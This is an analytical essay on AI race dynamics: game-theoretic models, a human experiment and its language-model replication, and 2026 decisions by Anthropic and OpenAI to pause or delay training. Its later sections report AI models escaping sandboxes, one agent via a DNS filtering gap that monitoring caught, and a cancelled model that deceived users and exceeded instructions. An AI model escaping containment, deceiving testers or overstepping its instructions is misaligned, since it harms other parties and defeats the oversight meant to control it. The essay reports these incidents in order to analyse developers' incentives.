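A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge can't tell when a gamble would help them. But when enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, shared knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, because a leader with a comfortable lead knows it can be careful and still stay ahead. The second row shows this exception, which the paper discusses even though its abstract says that more knowledge always means more danger. With five teams instead of two, the 0 percent in the first row becomes 60 percent.

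The model doesn't show that secrecy would help developers slow down, because its teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose only once. They never find out whether a rival has kept a promise, and they couldn't respond if they did.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose between a baseline programme and a faster one that does less to reduce risk. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of going faster, both countries tend to accelerate. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The second case resembles the c = 1.5 column more than the report's title suggests.

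*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would be a trust dilemma. Those who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. The paper argues that, under these assumptions, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. It also argues that a system able to defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end liberal democracy at home.

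In their payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back while the other races 0. (This takes the first number in each cell as the column player's. On the usual reading, with the row player first, restraint would always be best, which is not what their text describes.)

Both camps agree that mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint. They disagree about whether a state that races alone also does worse than it would under mutual restraint, so Katzke and Futerman need to show that it does, as well as that a mutual race would be terrible. One of the dangers they describe, the pressure to skip safety work because a rival is close, would mostly disappear for a state racing alone. The others would remain, and they make this a trust dilemma. But Katzke and Futerman only assume for the sake of argument that racing could bring a decisive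 advantage. A government that believed in that advantage and doubted the dangers would still see a prisoner's dilemma.

They also show how a state might race out of fear alone. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will then build it, although it would gladly have held back if China had too.

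A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a formula for when racing is worse than pausing, assuming the rival pauses. Let W be how good it is to win with an AI that does what its makers want, and D how bad it is if the AI escapes control and causes doom, both measured relative to a world where nobody builds it. Racing is worse if the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if W and D are equal.

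One reader commented that superintelligence could let a particular leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. W could then be very large for that leader, even if it is modest for the country, and the threshold would rise. The post also assumes that the first AI to arrive determines the outcome, so a second racer adds no danger. Racing therefore remains the best reply to racing at any chance of doom below 100 percent, as in the version of the small game where the cost is c either way.

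*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange between two AI chief executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. A player in a trust dilemma would answer the same way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". His answer fits a prisoner's dilemma at least as well, because players there also prefer a mutual pause but need enforcement to keep it. In a trust dilemma, proof that the others had stopped would be enough. Neither man gave up anything by answering as he did, so the answers are weak evidence of what either company would do.

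### When one side is ahead

Rivals are rarely equally advanced, and a lead changes their incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that wins after pausing faces no such risk. The model's "pause" is closer to pacing than to a permanent stop, because one state eventually builds superintelligence safely even when both pause.

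A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is now the size of the winner's advantage. Catastrophe costs both states C. A further parameter, σ, stands for uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly decides the race. Each state has two thresholds for C, one above which it pauses if its rival pauses, and a higher one above which it pauses even if its rival races. For equally capable states, the paper's formulas give:

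| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pauses if the rival does, above | Pauses even if the rival races, above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C, the cost of catastrophe, is below 1.6, which the paper calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 (Trust), mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 8.9 (Safe Harmony), both states pause. More uncertainty about the technology or a smaller prize lowers both thresholds, so pausing becomes rational at a lower C.

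The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is ahead. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this leader pauses and the laggard races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. At C = 3, two equal states would be in a trust dilemma, but with this lead the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused. A comfortable lead can therefore make the leader more careful and the laggard less careful. When C is above about 3.6, both states pause, and the leader's caution removes the trust problem.

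These numbers depend heavily on the 15 percent, which comes from surveys of AI researchers about several kinds of very bad outcome. At 5 percent, the Trust world for equal states shrinks to values of C between 2.9 and 5.2. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, summits and new government safety institutes since 2023. But C is measured relative to the value of winning, and governments may have come to value winning more over the same years.

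### When firms can watch and respond

In a one-shot game, a developer that pauses can't resume if its rival races ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment and see each other's progress.

Each firm picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the frontier is above the threshold, in which case both firms face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time) that may grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since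 α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

The paper compares two pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race until they reach the safety threshold, then follow it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race because waiting would take too long. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response, which can mean waiting.

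| Hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

(When the hazard changes with distance, the paper replaces it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

The lower cutoff exists because a firm that always races sets the frontier itself. It faces the same danger whether or not its rival races too, and earns at least as much as it would if both raced. So neither firm will accept pacing if joint racing is worth more. Above the upper cutoff, a firm ahead of a rival that never slows down gains by staying at the threshold for a while, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up.

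In a numerical example, the hazard is constant above the threshold, α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5, r = 0.25, and time is in years. The firms start level, at the threshold. Joint pacing is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 6.67, times a firm's current annual profit, and joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + hazard) times that profit.

| Hazard per year | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
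| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10 | 39% |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 6.67 | 4 | 86% |

These values show what the two firms would choose if they decided together, but each might choose differently alone. The break-even hazard of 0.10 happens to equal the paper's lower cutoff, but the upper cutoff depends on α and g, so the difference α − β doesn't determine it. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the upper cutoff is 0.25. At a hazard of 0.20, the firms can then end up in an equilibrium where both race and get 4 each, although they would get 6.67 each if both paced. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the upper cutoff is 0.15, so joint racing at a hazard of 0.20 is not an equilibrium. The firms would gain equally from pacing in both cases, but only in the first might they fail to coordinate on it.

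Firms lose less by pacing when safety progress is faster, because they can advance more quickly. With g = 0.8 instead of 0.5, joint pacing is worth 11.1, which is more than racing is worth even at a hazard of 0.05. The paper finds that patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance.

### Hidden progress and doubtful rivals

Developers often use new models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before deployment, during which new capabilities stay hidden and bring neither profit nor danger. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race unnoticed for the whole lag and build a lead. When its rival finds out, it may start racing too, but the cheating firm keeps its lead and earns more from it until disaster strikes.

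In the middle range of hazards, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and the other numbers as before, the longest lag at which pacing can last is about eleven months at a hazard of 0.12 and nearly six years at 0.20. Pacing fails at low hazards however short the lag is, and it can survive any lag at high hazards. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model, so more openness can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

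Openness helps here because firms that pace learn whether their rival is still pacing, and each has a reason not to cheat if the other might respond. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, openness does harm because teams learn which rivals are strong enough to be worth gambling against.

Even this kind of openness can backfire when firms doubt each other. *Racing to Ruin* presents a related model in which stopping is permanent and existing technology is safe once development stops. Each firm thinks its rival may not be rational, but a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If the chance that the rival is rational is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If that chance is somewhat higher, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster.

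Faster news of a rival's decision encourages a firm to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow. But it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until the rival has proved that it has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In one example where racing is very dangerous, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent. The firms can agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. At delays between 2.3 and 0.6 units, that agreement breaks down because waiting for proof is too attractive. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes the better choice. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, although a large one would help.

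### When the firms would rather race

At a hazard of 0.05 in the worked example, racing is worth 10 to each firm and pacing is worth 6.67. Each firm would prefer racing even if it didn't fear the other. An enforceable agreement between them wouldn't slow development, because both would want to agree to race, and a merged company that kept both firms' profits would also choose to race. Yet racing carries a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and disaster is certain if they race forever. Firms that discount profits at 25 percent a year can rationally accept this because they count only the loss of their own future profits, not what everyone else would lose.

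If both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual pausing, and each would race whatever the other does, game theorists call the situation a deadlock. From outside it looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides race in either game, but the remedies differ.

| Game | Would a firm race against a pausing rival? | What do both firms prefer? | What would slow them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Mutual pausing | An agreement with penalties |
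| Trust dilemma | No | Mutual pausing | Assurance that the rival will pause |
| Deadlock | Yes | Mutual racing | Outsiders making the danger costly to the firms |

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any social losses into account. In the worked example, if each firm lost an extra 20 times its current annual profit when disaster struck, the value of joint racing at a hazard of 0.05 would fall to 6.67, the same as pacing. A court could impose such a loss after a serious but limited accident. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or compensate, so firms would have to face the cost beforehand, for instance through a tax or a legal limit.

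In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace drew the same distinction between harm to others and failures to coordinate. In one of her examples, a person is deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet. They think there is a 1 percent chance that this model is the one that endangers humanity, and they value the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. By their own values, the expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of a career. Cancelling would badly damage their career, so they deploy, even without a rival. A rival would make the problem worse, because someone who expects others to deploy anyway has even less reason to hold back.

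Similar incentives can arise after development. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person check the result. Businesses then gain by using AI work that nobody has checked, while society bears much of the risk.

Both problems can occur in the same market. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, so they would gain from stopping together. Below that size, they expect to profit from AGI, and an agreement that serves their interests need not protect anyone else.

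Better coordination can also fail to protect outsiders enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a monopolist develops the technology until the extra profit no longer justifies the risk to its own earnings. Two firms that see each other's decisions perfectly always develop it at least that far, so even their most cautious equilibrium leaves outsiders with a risk they might have refused.

### Two players who agree about the danger

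Most of these models treat a country or a company as one person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American policy results from many smaller contests, including a presidential election every four years. This can change which game is played. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1.5 for a country in the small game, but the current leader counts only a third of that loss because most of the danger lies beyond their time in office. The leader then acts on c = 0.5 and sees a prisoner's dilemma, while the country faces a trust dilemma. A chief executive who expects to leave in two years might discount a company's losses in the same way.

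Adding players makes a pause harder to trust. If a single racer would spoil the pause, and each of ten rivals independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping to it, the chance that all ten will is only about 60 percent. Fudenberg and Koh show that their upper limit on how far firms go also applies to more than two firms, but only when every firm immediately sees every other firm stop.

Disagreement about the danger may matter more than the number of players. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, but AI developers disagree about the risks. If developer A believes that c is 0.5 and developer B believes it is 1.5, A will race whatever B does. B knows this and races too, because racing is its best response when A races. One optimist is then enough to start a race that the other developer didn't want. If B instead believes c is 3,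 it pauses and A races alone. A race can also start without an optimist. If both believe c is 1.5 but B wrongly thinks A is an optimist, B will race, and A will have good reason to follow. Public evidence of danger can therefore change behaviour in a way that private worry can't, because it shows each developer what the others believe.

In the models, whether racing is rational depends on α, β and the hazard, but there are no reliable estimates of these for today's frontier developers. Experiments with people in simplified races can test whether players respond to incentives as the theory predicts, but they can't provide those estimates.

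The safety threshold may be the hardest part of Fudenberg and Koh's model to apply. In the model, both firms know exactly where the threshold is, and it rises at the same speed whatever they do. Real developers disagree about how well current safety methods work, so each of two firms could sincerely believe that it was pacing while the other raced. Developers also do much of the safety research themselves, so a slowdown could change how fast the threshold rises. Pacing would be worth more than the model implies if a slowdown freed staff to work on safety, and less if safety researchers need the newest models to make progress.

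## How far do incentives decide what developers actually do?

Game theorists usually assume that players choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do when a little real money is at stake. They recruited 471 people online to act as companies in a technology race, and included 338 of them in the main analysis.

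### People in a simplified race

Participants played in pairs. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more in every round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

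But a setback could wipe out everything a player had earned in the race. Only winners and tied players faced this risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At the 60 percent cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at the 90 percent cap than at the 60 percent cap. They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict how often that participant chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at either cap, even though the higher cap cuts expected earnings by three quarters when both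 players always choose Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that behaviour didn't fit their original model. People in that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than people in the other two groups. But 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the difference is no longer significant.

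With their predictions gone, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They found three:

- **The opponent's last move.** Among players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.
- **Position in the race.** After a round in which both had played Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe.
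- **The first round.** People who opened with Unsafe had odds of choosing it later that were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high.

The finding about opponents is the most robust, though it also depends on the method. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.3 and just misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs who played aggressively throughout, although early copying could have made them aggressive.

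The finding about position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that leaves out the first-round choice. Among players whose own last move was Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that all three patterns are associations, because every move depends on everything both players did before it.

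### What the race paid

The paper gives formulas for the expected earnings of players who never change their choice. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 each, which is half the prize plus one unit for each of nine rounds. Two who always choose Unsafe get 68 each before accounting for the setback risk and 68 × (1 − cap) after.

| Expected total for a player who | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
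| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plays Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Plays Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Plays Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Plays Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At the 10 percent cap, both players earn more by racing (61.2 each) than by holding back (59 each), so the game is a deadlock. We therefore can't learn from the most reckless group in the experiment whether competition pushes people into something they would rather avoid.

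At the two higher caps, each player does best by matching the other, as in a trust dilemma. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only at caps between about 13 and 51 percent, and no group played with a cap in that range. Real participants could also vary their choices from round to round, so never playing Unsafe is risky at every cap. A rival who plays Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race at the 90 percent cap, that rival faces only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

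Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. But every participant had one rival and raced for the same prize, so no group faced less pressure than another, which the paper lists as a limitation. To test the effect of competition, the researchers would have needed a group that raced alone, or for a smaller prize, with everything else unchanged. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe for the extra 1.4 units per round without caring who won. Copying an opponent's last move is also common in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where nobody is racing.

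The experiment also differs from AI in that a player who falls behind is safe from the setback. At the 90 percent cap, the paper's best strategy against an Unsafe rival is to stay half a step behind on purpose. A company that falls behind in AI is not protected from a catastrophe its rival causes.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a larger team that included both researchers gave the game to language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. The share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human rate of 56 percent, and three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

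All these players faced the same rules and payoffs, so incentives alone can't explain the differences between them. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The gap between the two companies mattered more for GPT-5-nano, and the risk cap mattered more for two of the Gemini models.

The models may not have been responding to incentives at all. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Retelling the game as a different story, with the letters P and Q in place of Safe and Unsafe, shifted its choices by up to 34 percentage points. The audit covered only Qwen, and the larger models may have followed the race much better.

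Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. But when one sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as very tolerant of risk, the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. That sentence changed behaviour more than position did, and it reversed the effect of position. Unsafe play also didn't rise steadily with the number of rivals. The researchers present these comparisons as exploratory.

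### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Real developers have far more than £2 at stake. The strongest system-level claim is that competition leaves companies no choice, because any company that holds back loses its position. A single company that accepted a serious disadvantage for the sake of safety, when it could have avoided it, would refute this claim. A few exceptions would not refute the weaker claim that competition makes sacrifices for safety rare, brief and small.

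Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally fits both claims. Such a promise doesn't constrain the company until the conditions for a pause arrive, and then it requires the company to let its rivals get ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic can still pause, but its leaders will now decide at the time, under whatever pressure they face, and neither staff nor rivals can be sure in advance what they will decide.

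In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) offers an explanation from inside Anthropic. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left in late summer 2026. Zarkesh describes Anthropic's founding premise as sincere and its chief executive as driven by "immense care for the world", but argues that this sincerity creates a problem. People who believe their company will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that help it stay there.

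Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to work on more capable AI. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. According to the letter, competition led Anthropic to reverse two safety policies. It abandoned its promise to pause, and it dropped its decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI provider doesn't store what its business customers send.

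The letter also describes an incentive to think badly of rivals. Anthropic justifies advancing frontier AI partly by its distrust of other developers, so the more charitably its staff judge OpenAI, the harder their work is to defend. Enmity towards rivals raises the danger in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. A company can feel that enmity without being greedy if it believes its rivals would handle the technology badly.

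This makes the letter hard to use as evidence for either level. The pressure comes from competition, but it works through a belief, and leaders who trusted OpenAI more would feel less of it. Zarkesh infers the belief's influence mostly from the direction the company moved, but ordinary commercial ambition could have moved it the same way. Calvin's list of Anthropic's conduct includes a comment that closely fits Zarkesh's account, "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that item better.

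### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Some headlines wrongly called the delay a pause on the model's release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) noted that the delay did not include the company's other research and development.

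Anthropic is giving up mainly time, but also staff who build its models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay could use up half of that lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

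Investors didn't seem to mind. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since the price may have reacted to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The company could also afford to wait. It had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

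Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. But the company was also under a lot of outside pressure. On the day of the stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and several well-known safety researchers had recently broken with the company. A company that recruits people by promising to be careful has more to lose from such criticism than one that doesn't. The timing is consistent with either a free choice or a response to critics, and the public record doesn't show which it was.

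Whichever it was, the delay is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies have no choice, because no law or agreement with rivals required it. The weaker claim fits the evidence much better, since the delay lasted only six weeks and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

The announcement also gives a rough idea of how much competition constrains Amodei. He wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. A first trial might be short for practical reasons, but the gap is what one would expect from someone who will accept a much longer wait if his rivals must accept it too.

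### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled model

OpenAI stopped frontier training twice in 2026, both times after something went wrong. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first stop on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers run tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the escape, which had affected Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

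"Critical" is a level in OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. So the August slowdown may partly have been OpenAI keeping a promise it had made before keeping it required any sacrifice. The slowdown didn't hold Astra back for long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for release, and the model launched that month.

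The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a Beijing newspaper's report on the company's announcement, gives the most detailed account of the cause. An AI agent working on an information-search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

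OpenAI lost eleven days of frontier training and testing, and it abandoned the training run in which the escape happened. ChatGPT and the company's paid services for developers kept running, so its customers noticed nothing. OpenAI also launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during the pause.

Self-interest could explain all of this. A third escape might have done serious damage to another company and led to lawsuits and new regulation, so the incident made it riskier for OpenAI to carry on. Pausing was also less risky than it would have been a year earlier, because OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, had slowed down too. After its own models broke out of test environments, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused training that it considered non-essential.

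On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

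OpenAI gave up a major improvement by cancelling the model, but it still had a new flagship to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, particularly for unsupervised work. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel it. A harder test of whether developers will act against their incentives would be a model that customers would love and that endangers only other people.

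These decisions look very different from the rushed launch of GPT-4o in 2024, although Altman ran the company both times. Weaker competition can't explain the change, since Gangwar describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed". The obvious difference is that by 2026 its models had attacked another company and deceived their testers, and OpenAI itself would have suffered the consequences of the next failure. People who say that incentives decide everything often mean only the incentive to race, but if this difference explains the change, incentives also pushed OpenAI towards caution.

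The clearest counterexample would be a company stopping for a long time, without an incident prompting it, while its rivals continued at full speed. Neither company has done this yet. No incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and its rivals may turn out to have continued at full speed.

### What gives a company room to choose

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a developer could copy the work of two leading independent testing groups for about $25 million a year. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a tenth of a percent to that cost. People who worked at AI companies thought 1 percent was more realistic once delay, staff and added complexity were counted. At either figure, competition doesn't force developers to skip such testing. It may still force them to avoid long delays, which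 hurt a company more when its next competitor is close behind.

A lead gives a company room to delay a release, provided that it is willing to lose some of that lead. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure about the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. Anthropic arguably gave up the chance to have ChatGPT's success. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and the race began anyway, yet Anthropic still reached the frontier. The episode suggests that a company can lose a large lead and survive, at least early on when few others are competing. Zarkesh complains that Anthropic later set a very high bar for any decision that risked falling behind.

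Voting control protects leaders from investors who want them to move faster. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's public shareholders would have almost no say in running it. A trust whose members may not directly hold Anthropic shares elects most of the board, and one special share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell, but they can't vote the founders out. This gives the founders' own views more weight. The same share would also protect them if they decided to race and shareholders wanted caution.

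Legal control can also fail in practice, as it did when OpenAI's staff forced the nonprofit board to take Altman back in 2023.

A company can benefit from a reputation for caution. Amodei writes that when new recruits chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies became much more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible wherever skilled researchers are scarce and can choose between employers. It works only for practices that recruits care about and can see, such as publishing safety tests, and not for those they can hardly judge, such as how well a company guards its model weights.

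### What narrows the choice from inside

Employees who own shares bear part of the cost of slowing down. Suppose an engineer has $5 million in company stock and expects a long pause to cut the price by 20 percent. The pause would cost the engineer $1 million, while the benefits would be spread across everyone who might otherwise be harmed. A planned share sale may have given OpenAI's staff a similar motive when they demanded Altman's return.

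Owning shares doesn't always give staff a reason to favour speed. If the 7 percent rise on 30 November was a response to the delay, the same engineer gained about $350,000 from the delay. Owning shares also gives staff a reason to fear a scandal or an accident that would ruin the company, but it doesn't make them care about harm that never affects the share price.

Hiring and resignations can change a company's outlook quite quickly. In a hypothetical AI developer with 1,000 employees, half think the company should slow down. Each year 20 percent of that half leave, compared with 5 percent of the others, and the company hires nobody. After three years, 256 of the doubters and about 429 of the others remain, so the share who want to slow down falls from 50 to 37 percent. If the company then fills the vacancies with people who admire its current strategy, the share falls further.

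Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people. This may have made the company more careful when staff had to choose between safety and profit, but it helps much less if the altruists agree that keeping Anthropic ahead is the best thing they can do for the world. Zarkesh, who saw the full extent of their own motivated reasoning only after leaving, writes that shared biases are particularly hard to recognise among intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues.

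Promotion matters most, because senior people decide whether to delay a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. If a company promotes people mainly for finishing models on time, the leaders who consider advice to wait will eventually be people who are good at meeting deadlines. Anthropic's transfer of senior leaders to safety work could have the opposite effect, as long as the people who move do as well in their careers as those who stay to build the next model.

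## Can a catastrophe happen that nobody chose?

Most of the explanations so far involve someone who knowingly took a risk, such as an executive who kept to a launch date or a government that chose to race. The strongest system-level claim is that disaster could follow even if everyone behaves reasonably and every AI system does what its owner wants. If so, neither more careful executives nor more obedient AI would be enough to prevent it.

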